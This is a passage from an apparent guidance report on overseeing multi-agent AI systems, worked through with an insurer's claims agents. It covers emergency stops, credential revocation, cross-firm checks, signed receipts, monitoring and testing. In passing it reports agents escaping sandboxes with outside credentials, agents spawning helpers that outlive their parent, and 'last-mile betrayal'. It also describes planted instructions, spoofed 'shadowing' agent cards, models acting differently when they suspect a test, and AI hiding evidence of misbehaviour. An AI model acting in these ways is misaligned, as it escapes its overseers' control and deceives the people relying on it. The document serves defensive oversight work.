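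### Stopping agents and undoing their actions

The insurer should stop a harmful run without waiting to find the cause. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The insurer's agents would handle about 56 claims in that time. A named person on each shift should have the authority to stop the agents without asking for approval.

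Suppose a handler confirms that the triage agent is releasing claims with altered invoices, and that an update has let it launch helper agents. The insurer can respond in five steps and rehearse each on dummy claims.

| Step | Action | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Block new launches, suspend triage, then suspend its helpers | Stop triage mid-claim and check that no helper is still running a minute later |
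| 2. Revoke | Withdraw the agents' credentials and unused payment tokens | Try every old credential and token from a script; each attempt should fail |
| 3. Preserve | Copy the logs, shared files and job queues, and pause scheduled deletion | Have a colleague reconstruct a dummy claim from the copies alone |
| 4. Reverse | Restore altered records and ask the bank to recall wrong payments | Undo a set of dummy changes and compare the records with the originals |
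| 5. Inform | Contact affected customers, staff and suppliers | Time how long it takes to list everyone affected, and check the list against the dummy claims |

The deployer has to stop Triage before its helpers, because Triage could replace them if it were still running. The deployer then revokes the agents' credentials, because queued jobs and copied credentials could still work after the agents stop. Agents that lose their credentials while still running may look for another way to finish the task, so revocation comes second. But if stopping the agents takes more than a few seconds, the gateway should block payments immediately.

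Preserving the evidence comes before any repair, because restoring a record can overwrite that evidence. The platform should also suspend agents instead of deleting them, because deletion could destroy working files that were never logged.

To decide what to reverse, the insurer can follow the trace from the faulty step to every later action that used its output. Restoring the whole claims database from a backup would be simpler, but it would also erase valid changes to other customers' claims. The insurer should undo dependent changes in reverse order, starting with the most recent. It can't undo everything. A bank may fail to recover a transfer, and a customer who received a wrong refusal letter needs a correction. (The law may also require the insurer to report the incident, as a later section explains.)

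### What a partial stop can break

Stopping one agent while the others keep running can cause new faults. If only triage stops, intake keeps creating records that nobody processes, and the payment agent can still use any valid token it has already received. If only the payment agent stops, triage keeps issuing tokens that expire after 15 minutes. When the payment agent restarts, the gateway will refuse the expired tokens, and the agent may retry them in bulk. The insurer should therefore also pause handoffs into and out of any agent it stops.

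An agent can also stop halfway through an action. If the payment agent sends a transfer and stops before logging it, a restarted copy may pay the same claim again. Before restarting, the insurer should compare the bank's records with its own and account for every payment that appears in only one of them. A rehearsal should test this by stopping the agent between the transfer and the log entry.

A complete stop avoids these mismatches but sends all the work to people. At about 670 claims a day and ten minutes each, the insurer would need about 14 handlers working eight-hour shifts. Most insurers that have automated this work probably won't have that many to spare, so they should decide in advance which claims to handle first, such as those from families who can't live in their homes.

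The insurer depends on its suppliers when an alarm involves agents it doesn't run. It can cut the connection to supplier C's fraud check but can't stop a process on C's servers or confirm that C has deleted a claim sent by mistake. On supplier A's platform, a stop button may end only the agent the insurer selected. The insurer should rehearse stopping agents with supplier A and check the platform's list of running agents afterwards.

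## Checking interactions with agents run by other organisations

Suppose a customer asks her AI assistant, which runs on another company's servers, to file an insurance claim for a broken window. The assistant sends the photos and the invoice to the insurer's intake agent and answers its questions. The insurer can log every message between the two agents, but it can't see the assistant's instructions or reasoning, stop it, or test it on dummy claims. It can only test its own intake agent, by having it deal with simulated assistants. Reid and colleagues suggest this where firms have no shared test environment, but they warn that the result depends strongly on what the tester assumes about how other firms build their agents.

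The insurer may not know it is dealing with an agent. An undeclared agent can use the web form meant for people, and Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. The insurer should therefore run the same checks on every outside message, whoever seems to have sent it.

### Five checks at the border

| Check | Rule at the insurer | What still gets through |
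|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender holds a login or key that the insurer can tie to a person or firm | A known sender whose agent misbehaves |
| Authority | The customer has allowed this agent to claim on this policy | A permitted request that she didn't want |
| Form | The message fits the schema, and its attachments are of accepted types | A valid field with a false value |
| Rate | No sender files more than five claims a day | One person with many identities |
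| Content | Software strips hidden text and flags instructions aimed at agents | A lie in ordinary words |

The assistant's authority has to come from the customer, not from its own statement. The customer can log in to the insurer's site and grant the assistant a token that covers one claim and doesn't let it change the bank account. The gateway should check the token again when the assistant accepts a settlement, as with internal payments. Mistakes between firms are harder to undo. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer halves its agent's $20,000 spending limit during a negotiation, but the agent closes a deal above the new limit without rechecking, and the buyer can't reverse the deal alone. A one-day cooling-off period before a settlement becomes binding would give the customer time to object.

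Agents run by other organisations can hide instructions in text that a deployer's agents read. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One defence is to have an agent with no permission to act reword outside text before any other agent reads it. Rewording can break up a planted instruction, but it can also change details such as a date, so the final check before payment must still use the customer's original message.

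The intake agent also shouldn't judge from the conversation whether the other side is honest. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, whereas competent human players win about equally often in either role.

### What identity proves

A verified identity shows who is responsible for an agent, but not how the agent will behave. Chan (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argues that tying an agent's actions to a person or legal entity can help to establish trust and discourage misuse. However, an honest customer's agent may still misreport a date after a faulty update, or follow instructions hidden in a web page.

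A good record is weaker evidence of an agent's future honesty than it seems. If an assistant has filed 50 claims of about $200 and all were honest, the rule of three puts its rate of bad claims below about 6% with 95% confidence, but this applies only to similar claims. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. The insurer should therefore limit how much any outside agent can obtain without a person's approval, even if the agent has a clean record.

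The insurer can rely on the logins it already issues to its own customers. It is harder to check an agent acting for a stranger, such as a driver who is claiming against a customer's policy after the customer hit their car. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for portable digital credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem with encryption until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because nobody can reach everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

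### What an agent card declares

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is an open standard for agents that delegate work across firms. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and that the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August. An agent that accepts work over A2A publishes an agent card, a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.

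The agent that sends the request doesn't need a card. When the customer's assistant contacts the intake agent, the assistant can read the insurer's card, but the insurer gets only credentials and messages. The insurer reads cards when it sends work out. Suppose it adds a repairs agent that places orders with a building firm's agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* would give it these answers about the builder's agent:

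| Question | Field in the card | Required |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do? | Name, description, skills | Yes |
| Where can others reach it, and in which protocol version? | Supported interfaces | Yes |
| Which version of the agent is this? | Version | Yes |
| Can it send live updates? | Capabilities | Yes |
| Which firm provides it? | Provider | No |
| Who signed the card? | Signatures | No |
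| Which model and tools does it use? | None | |
| Does it follow instructions found in other agents' messages? | None | |
| May it pass the work to another agent? | None | |
| What does it log, and how often does it fail? | None | |

A provider could publish the missing facts through an extension, but the standard fields don't include them. The omission is deliberate, because A2A lets firms work together without revealing their agents' plans, memory or tools. The specification calls even the skills field "largely a descriptive concept". The field lists what the agent is likely to do well but gives no measured success rate.

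A signature lets the reader detect changes to the card. The provider's software puts the card into a standard form and signs it with a private key, and the reader checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the endpoint (the address that receives the work). In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, which uses a false card identical to a trusted one except for that address. A false card's description can also contain instructions, which then enter the reading agent's prompt.

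*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that signing a card is optional for providers, but that readers should verify a signature when there is one. In the open-source framework AG2, a developer has to switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. An attacker could therefore remove the signature and hope that the reader accepts an unsigned card, so the insurer should refuse unsigned cards from firms that normally sign. It should also get the builder's public key through the contract, because a forger can sign a false card with a new key and include a link to that key, and the signature would be mathematically valid.

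A genuine signature doesn't prove that the card's claims are true. The A2A project offers tools that test whether an agent's messages follow the protocol, but the builder's agent could pass all those tests and still send a roofer to the wrong house.

### Joining two firms' records

To investigate a failed repair, the two firms must match their logs. A2A supplies some of the identifiers they need to do this. The sender creates an ID for each message, the receiving server creates an ID for each task, and an optional context ID groups related tasks. Ghumare notes that each layer of such a system keeps separate records and advises developers to include the task and context IDs in their traces from the start.

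The insurer can also send its own trace identifier. The builder should start a new trace and store that identifier as a link rather than adopt it, because a careless or hostile caller could reuse one identifier for several jobs and so mix up their records.

Shared identifiers show which entries belong together but not which entry is correct. Signed receipts add evidence about the handoff:

1. The insurer's software computes a fingerprint of the message and signs it together with the message ID and the time.
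2. The builder's software computes the fingerprint of what arrived and signs a receipt containing it.
3. Both firms keep both signatures, and each keeps the rest of its log private.

A2A's standard messages include no such receipt. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts*, the documentation for an open-source tool, describes a working implementation that can check every receipt for a task offline. The tool verifies each signature with a public key stored in the receipt, so two firms would still need to confirm separately whose key it is.

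Reid and colleagues propose a broader scheme for firms that share an environment, in which each firm signs the record of its own agents' actions and a common identity system links the records. Signing commits a firm to its account, which makes it easier to expose the firm if it later changes that account, but they caution that a signature doesn't prove that an action happened.

### A disputed repair order

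Suppose the insurer orders a fence repair for up to $1,900. Five minutes later, the customer withdraws one item and the repairs agent lowers the limit, but the builder still bills $1,900.

| Time | Insurer's log | Builder's log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Sent message 1, limit $1,900 | Received message 1, limit $1,900 |
| 14:07 | Sent message 2, limit $1,400 | No entry |
| 14:20 | No entry | Bought materials for the $1,900 job |
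| Next day | Received a bill for $1,900 | Sent a bill for $1,900 |

Two organisations' logs of the same task could differ even if neither organisation has falsified its own. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the receiving agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and firms must not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

If the insurer holds the builder's signed receipt for message 2, the message reached the builder's software, and the error is on the builder's side. But if the fingerprint in the receipt doesn't match the message the insurer sent, the text probably changed on the way, and the firms can compare the copies they kept.

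Without a receipt, the insurer can't prove delivery. Its signature shows that it wrote message 2, but not that it did so before the bill arrived. To show that, it would need to have already sent a fingerprint of its log to an outside auditor. The builder may have missed the message or withheld the receipt. The firms should therefore agree in advance that a change takes effect only when the receipt comes back. If the insurer's software had raised an alarm after five minutes without a receipt, a person could have called the builder at 14:12, before the builder bought anything.

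The agreement should also limit what each side has to reveal. For this dispute, the firms could share the messages and receipts for one task, along with the log entries between the order and the bill. Each would check the other's copy of a message against the signed fingerprint, so neither could substitute a new version. They would keep prompts, other customers' files and the builder's prices for other jobs private. These records can show which side lost the message, but they may not explain why.

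Receipts can't settle what a word means. If the insurer intended $1,400 to include tax and the builder added 10%, the bill would be $1,540, and both firms would hold identical, validly signed messages. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence. They recommend a shared vocabulary and a step in which both agents state the terms in a structured form before either commits. Here, "total payable including tax" would have prevented the dispute. (Who pays when several firms share the blame is a legal question for a later section.)

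### Failures that only a population reveals

Some failures look harmless in each firm's own records. Suppose customers of 30 insurers use the same claims assistant, and each insurer gets 400 claims a month from it. Normally, one claim in 1,000 lists an item the customer never owned. After an update, the assistant invents such an item in one claim in 200.

| | Expected before the update | Expected after the update |
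|---|---|---|
| One insurer | 0.4 a month | 2 a month |
| All 30 insurers | 12 a month | 60 a month |

Even an insurer that caught every false item could conclude little from finding two in a month, because about 6% of insurers would have received two or more by chance in a month before the update. A rise from 12 to 60 a month across all 30 insurers is clearly too large to be chance.

Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These programs were not language models, but agents that set prices could have the same effect. Any one seller's log would show only ordinary reactions to its rivals.

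One person can also pose as many people, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. At the insurer, one person could file 200 claims through 200 accounts without any account exceeding the limit of five a day.

### Who could watch the population

A marketplace is well placed to monitor agents because every listing, bid and sale passes through it. It could suspend sellers whose prices move together suspiciously. But a marketplace that charges commission may earn more when prices rise, and the colluding firms profit too. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the shared rules must make monitoring compulsory.

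A payment network has data on transactions across many shops and platforms. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. This could support monitoring, but the network doesn't have the messages that led to a payment. It would also miss a false insurance claim that the insurer refused to pay.

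On the open internet, no platform sits between the agents, and the infrastructure to monitor their interactions doesn't exist yet. A public body could collect reports from firms that share no platform, but firms have little reason to volunteer embarrassing failures. Existing incident databases mostly capture harms that have become public.

Firms will object that pooled data exposes their sales, prices and fraud rules to rivals. Current price data could even help firms collude. An independent operator can reduce this risk by collecting only what it needs and returning only alarms. In the claims assistant example, each insurer would report only how many claims it received through the assistant each month and how many false items it found. Reid and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead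 of customer data. The trial is good evidence that competitors will cooperate against fraud, but detecting an unfamiliar failure between agents may require more detailed data.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. A monitor has to link identities across firms to discover that 200 accounts belong to one person, and the same links would let it follow an honest customer from insurer to insurer. Replacing names with keyed fingerprints hides them from outsiders but not from whoever holds the key. Cryptographic credentials can prove a single fact, such as that a customer has sufficient funds, without revealing the account balance. A credential limited to one per person could work similarly, but the identity checks it requires are hard to carry out at scale. Monitors should therefore use counts for routine work and link identities only when a count justifies an investigation.

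### What exists and what remains a proposal

Chan uses "agent infrastructure" to mean shared systems outside the agents, comparable to HTTPS, which the web relies on for secure connections. Each row below covers one of the three functions the paper gives this infrastructure.

| Function | In use | Proposed or immature |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions to agents and the people behind them | Customer logins, signed agent cards, agent markers on card payments | A widely trusted issuer of agent identities, logs joined across firms |
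| Shape how agents interact | A2A's messages and task states | Common vocabularies, reputation systems that resist fake identities |
| Detect and remedy harmful actions | Each firm's own monitoring, databases of public incidents | Monitoring of whole populations, a halt that works across platforms |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also judges infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour to be less mature. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically, and software registries already withdraw faulty releases. If a failure spreads through several platforms, their operators would have to act together to stop it. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had convened these operators, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other firms' agents.

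## What providers document, and what can be tested without them

Several of the insurer's checks depend on facts that only its suppliers know. The insurer doesn't know which model the fraud check uses, and it learns of an update to supplier A's platform only if A announces it. Interaction documentation is a provider's account of how its model or agent behaves towards other agents. A deployer needs it on seven topics.

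| Topic | What the provider should state | What the deployer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Whether the agent can start others, how many, with what authority, and whether they stop when it stops | Finding agents that outlive their parent |
| Messages from other agents | Whether the agent treats them as information or as instructions | Preventing payments that nobody authorised |
| Steps on the provider's servers | Which models, tools and outside firms handle the data, and whether customers share a context | Checking isolation |
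| Logs | Which events the customer can export, for how long, and whether reasoning is complete or summarised | Reconstructing a run |
| Versions | What counts as a new version, how much notice customers get, and how long the old one stays available | Audits and replays |
| Tests with several agents | The versions, roles, number of runs and results | Deciding what is left to test |
| Known failures | What triggers each one, how often it happens, and any workaround | Choosing alarms and test cases |

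These statements are useful only if a deployer could prove them wrong. "Supports multi-agent workflows" is too vague to disprove. Suppose supplier A instead reported that version 4.2 of its triage agent obeyed an order planted in another agent's message in 6 of 1,000 trials, and supplied the messages. The insurer could repeat the trials. If its copy of the agent obeyed 30 times, chance wouldn't explain the difference, so either A's figure is wrong or the insurer's configuration makes the agent easier to mislead.

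### What the 2025 AI Agent Index found

The best survey of what providers publish is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. They screened 95 candidates and kept 30 prominent general-purpose agents: 12 chat products, 5 that operate a browser, and 13 enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Seven of them filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public material such as manuals, websites and demonstrations. A second annotator reviewed every entry, but nobody tested the agents. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

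Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with about 8% of entries in the other 37 fields. The enterprise platforms, the group most like supplier A's product, had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%.

Only four agents in the AI Agent Index had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four are among the 13 agents listed on the Index's *Further Details* page as having the highest levels of autonomy, and the other nine had no such evaluations. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who rely only on documents about the underlying model may get false assurance.

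Nearly all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If each of the insurer's three suppliers picked one of these families at random, there would be a 78% chance (1 − 6/27) that at least two picked the same one. Related models often make the same mistakes, so the insurer should ask each supplier which model it uses.

For many enterprise products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but on some enterprise platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Customers may also know little about the product itself. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, selects an OpenAI model automatically, and HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested Breeze's security but gives no method or results.

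The Index is limited evidence about the insurer's suppliers. It covers public documents as of 31 December 2025, and a paying customer may receive more than these. It excludes specialised products such as supplier C's fraud check. It shows that safety documentation is generally thin, but none of its eight safety fields covers how an agent behaves towards other agents, so it doesn't show how many providers describe delegation or sub-agents.

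### What system cards cover

Model developers publish more than most agent builders, chiefly in system cards, which report a model's test results and risks. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers topics including breaches of usage policy, false statements, hacking ability and autonomy. Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5 directs other agents, known as multi-agent orchestration, and reports this as a capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent that writes code or operates a computer. Those tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so the results are for a different configuration from the one customers use.

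A capability result can't replace documentation of how agents interact. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that about 1,000 agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This is evidence that a large team of agents can finish a hard task, but a program can check a formal proof line by line, so it would catch a mistake between two agents. The insurer has no such program for most claims, so it needs to know how often an agent drops a restriction or obeys an order it should have ignored.

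Test results can also change sharply between versions. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A deployer using the figure for the wrong version could misjudge the rate by a factor of twelve.

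Outside tests may also cover a different version from the one released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the models' system card, notes that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A test report should therefore identify the exact version tested and state how it differs from the released one.

Even when a deployer requests a fixed version, a different model may answer. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. When those safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 does if it is about biology. Few insurance claims would trigger a substitution, though a claim for losses from a computer attack conceivably could. The insurer should ask for a list of all possible substitutes and check its logs for them.

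The documents also change. Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 after release, when one safeguard began to pass requests to an Opus model. The insurer should keep a dated copy of every document it relies on and check for new versions.

### Access to reasoning and activations

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the burst-pipe claim, an investigator would want to find a sentence such as "the claim date is 3 April, so the loss happened after the policy began", but a summary might record only that the agent checked the policy dates. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces with visible reasoning for 10 of the 30 products, and summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces for another six. These figures are from the end of 2025 and cover finished products, so the insurer still has to ask what supplier B provides to customers who build on its model.

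Complete reasoning would help investigators, but it isn't a reliable record of what caused a decision, because it can omit influences such as another agent's remark. The insurer should use the reasoning to choose which step to replay and rely on the replay for evidence of the cause.

Activations are harder to obtain because suppliers of closed models don't give them to customers. The insurer therefore can't use the activation-based collusion detectors described earlier on those models. It could get activations by running an open-weight model (one whose developer lets others download it) on its own servers, but it would then have to operate those servers and do without the newest closed models.

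### Ten properties and who can check them

The table shows how far the insurer depends on its suppliers to check ten properties.

| Property | Can the insurer check it without the supplier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent pays only claims whose current version has a fraud score | Yes | The insurer's software records the version, the score it received and the payment |
| No agent changes the bank account after intake | Yes | The insurer's database refuses the change and logs the attempt |
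| Total payments on a claim stay within the limit | Yes | The gateway adds them up before each payment |
| At most 1% of cover decisions are wrong | More weakly | An unannounced update can put two versions into one audit sample |
| Agents don't obey orders in other agents' messages | More weakly | Tests cover only the wordings that someone tried |
| No two agents collude | More weakly | The insurer sees messages and outcomes but not activations |
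| The model has not changed since the last test | More weakly | A statistical test detects only changes in the behaviour it samples |
| Triage's helper agents stop when triage stops | No | A helper can keep running on supplier A's platform without contacting the insurer's systems |
| The fraud check keeps different insurers' claims apart | No | Supplier C could mix them without any visible effect on the score |
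| The fraud check passes claims to no other firm | No | The insurer can't see traffic that leaves C's servers |

The insurer needs no help with the first three because the evidence comes from its own systems. With that evidence, it can establish that supplier C returned a score for the right version, but not that C's software examined the claim properly.

The last three concern events on someone else's machines. A decoy might occasionally reveal a violation. For example, the insurer could put a unique web address in a dummy claim and watch for visits from unknown firms, but a lack of visits wouldn't prove that no violation had occurred.

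The ratings depend on how the insurer builds its system. If it ran an open-weight model on its own servers for policy lookup and payment, it would know exactly when that model changed and could examine its activations. If it bought a finished payment agent instead, it could lose some of the checks in the first three rows.

### Repeated tests with several agents

Without documentation, the insurer has to test how its agents treat each other's messages. It could run 300 dummy claims and, in each, insert a payment order into the message that policy lookup sends to the payment agent. If the payment agent followed none of these orders, the insurer could conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the agent follows such orders less than about 1% of the time. At 25 model calls per claim, the test would take 7,500 calls, or 1.5% of the monthly volume.

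That result would apply only to the wordings in the test. An attacker can keep trying new ones, and the insurer may not think of the one that works. Supplier B probably has results from far more attempts, so its list of known failures would be valuable.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. This suspicion could also explain part of the improvement in the sandbox results. Anthropic compensates with other evidence, such as reviews of internal transcripts and research into how the model works internally. A deployer has much less evidence, but it can test with renamed copies of real claims, as it does with its reviewers, and search any reasoning it receives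 for remarks about being tested.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to see how the system responds. It suits the insurer because many facts missing from supplier documents concern unusual conditions. The insurer can create these conditions in a test environment that can't make real payments.

| Injected fault | Correct response | Undocumented behaviour it can reveal |
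|---|---|---|
| Withhold the fraud score | The claim goes to a person | The connecting software fills in a default score |
| Deliver the same payment order twice | The gateway pays once | The agent treats a repeated message as new work |
| Change the loss date so that it contradicts the customer's letter | The final check stops the claim | Agents accept whatever another agent sends |
| Cut the connection to the model halfway through a claim | The agent resumes or reports the failure | The platform restarts the task with an older claim record |

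The faults should include plausible false information as well as broken connections, because the models in *OrchestraBench* handled tool faults but not wrong information in their context. An insurer that tested only broken connections might overestimate its agents' reliability.

Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. A bad default score is a minor risk if supplier C's servers fail once a year, but it could affect hundreds of claims if they fail every night during maintenance. The insurer can measure these failures from its side of the connection, but only C can say which are planned. The insurer also can't alter messages between intake and triage inside supplier A's platform unless A provides a way to do so.

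### Watching traffic and limiting what agents see

The insurer can learn some of what suppliers leave out by routing all traffic through its own gateway. If triage normally makes five model calls per claim and the number jumps to nine after an update, it may have started using helper agents. A new prompt could also cause the increase, but the insurer now has a specific question to ask. This works only if supplier A lets the insurer route the platform's model calls through the gateway and the agents can't access the gateway's records. METR argued in October 2026 that firms should treat monitoring tools as critical to security because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

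The insurer can also reduce how much it needs to find out by building restrictions into the system. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument. The software withholds the sources from the third agent, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Across 474 small writing tasks, the checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated.

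These results are only suggestive, because they come from a working system without a controlled comparison, all the agents used one model family, and the 52% is the checking agent's own verdict. The system also drafted the paper about itself under Waites' direction. But the principle doesn't depend on those numbers. If policy lookup can send the payment agent only "covered", "not covered" or "unclear", it can't pass on an order to pay. The insurer then needs to know less about how the payment agent treats written orders, although policy lookup could still send the wrong code.

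### Detecting a rise in handoff errors

Suppose the insurer suspects that an update has raised the share of handoffs with an error from 2% to 4%. To test this, it can compare a sample from before the update with one from after it. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. (Statisticians call this 80% power at the 5% level.) If *p*₁ is the old error rate and *p*₂ the new one, the number of handoffs needed in each period is approximately:

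*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 4%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Smaller changes take far more data to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 handoffs in each period, and a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800.

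The calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent. Handoffs from the same claim may share one mistake, so the insurer should sample only one per claim. At 670 claims a day, it would have 1,140 handoffs in less than two days. Checking them is quick if a program can recognise the error, such as a missing field. If a person has to spend five minutes judging each handoff, each period would require 95 hours of work.

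Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the insurer tested each of its six permitted links weekly at the 5% level, it would run 312 tests a year and could expect about 16 false alarms. A 0.1% level would reduce false alarms to about one every three years, but each test would need about 2,480 handoffs per period. The insurer should also rule out other causes, such as a storm, before it blames a supplier.

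### Detecting an undeclared model change

The insurer can test for a model change directly by giving the agent the same inputs before and after a suspected update. Borderline inputs work best. If triage releases a past claim as routine in 50% of runs and a new model would release it in 70%, the formula shows that detecting the change would take about 90 runs in each period. For an easy claim that triage decides correctly 99% of the time, detecting a fall to 98% would take about 2,300 runs in each period.

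A test on several borderline claims could work like this:

1. The insurer picks ten past claims and runs each 20 times to create a baseline.
2. It later runs each claim another 20 times and calculates how much the share released as routine has changed.
3. It adds up the ten changes, ignoring whether each was a rise or a fall.
4. A program pools the 40 results for each claim, randomly divides them into two groups of 20, and recalculates the total. It does this 1,000 times.
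5. If the real total is larger than at least 990 of the random ones, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

This is a permutation test. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, only that the runs are independent and that their order wouldn't matter if nothing had changed. At five model calls per run, a nightly test would use about 30,000 calls a month, or 6% of the insurer's volume, and would raise three or four false alarms a year. A weekly test would use less than 1%, but the insurer might process about 4,670 claims before noticing a change.

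An alarm shows that the agent's decisions have changed, but not why. Supplier A may have replaced the model, edited a hidden prompt or altered the surrounding software. The ten claims could also miss some changes, such as the model becoming more likely to follow another agent's orders, so the insurer should include some planted orders among its test inputs.

The insurer can test the fraud check by resending old dummy claims and comparing the new scores with the old ones. If C's software always gives the same score for the same input, any difference means the software has changed. However, repeated copies of a claim might look like fraud and raise the score. To avoid this, the insurer would need a test account from C.

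### Can a provider document combinations it has never seen?

Providers can reasonably object that they can't foresee every system customers might put their agent into. Hsu and colleagues accept that each deployed combination needs its own assessment, because components can fail in new ways when they work together. For example, Supplier B can't predict how its model will read a field that the insurer named "claim date".

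But a provider can make some statements that hold in every combination, if its own software enforces them. Hsu and colleagues propose that a platform should state a ceiling on what any agent running on it can do. For example, Supplier A might guarantee that no agent can start another unless the customer switches this on. The insurer could rely on this guarantee without A knowing anything about insurance, and a single counterexample would disprove it. Such a ceiling covers only containment, not whether the agents decide claims correctly.

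For other behaviour, a provider can state what it tested, on which version and under what conditions. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: a firm's own assertion, a test in the environment where the agent runs, and the same test run by a qualified independent assessor. If providers labelled each claim with its level of evidence, the insurer could focus its own tests on the claims with the weakest support.

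### Secrets, attackers and confidential disclosure

Another objection is that documentation may expose trade secrets or help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, and describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. These are fair reasons, but they apply to little of what the insurer needs. A supplier can keep its training methods secret and still disclose how much notice it gives of updates, which events customers can log, and whether agents can start other agents.

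Known failures are harder to disclose, because a list of planted orders that work would help a fraudster as well as an insurer testing its agents. A provider could publish the failure rate and give the exact wordings to customers in confidence, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. METR says it has its security tested at least once a year (METR, 2026), yet it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

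Confidentiality also makes conclusions harder to check. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR on those points. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on such private judgements, and points out that AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or disprove. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but a deployer that receives a vague assurance has much the same problem.

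Providers should therefore publish most interaction documentation and keep confidential only the details that would directly help an attacker or competitor. Customers can test public statements on their own systems and compare results with each other. They can't easily compare results if each has signed a separate confidentiality agreement.

### Access for outside assessors

An outside assessor with access to a provider's systems could check things that no customer can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release isn't enough, partly because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model. Apollo is seeking this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument also applies to supplier C, where keeping customers' data separate depends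 on C's servers as well as its model.

In July 2026, METR outlined which questions outside investigations of agents' misbehaviour should answer, what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. METR already had some experience of such access from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had involved.

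In October, Anthropic went further and began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Transluce, one of the four, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The arrangements differ in what the assessors can see and publish.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
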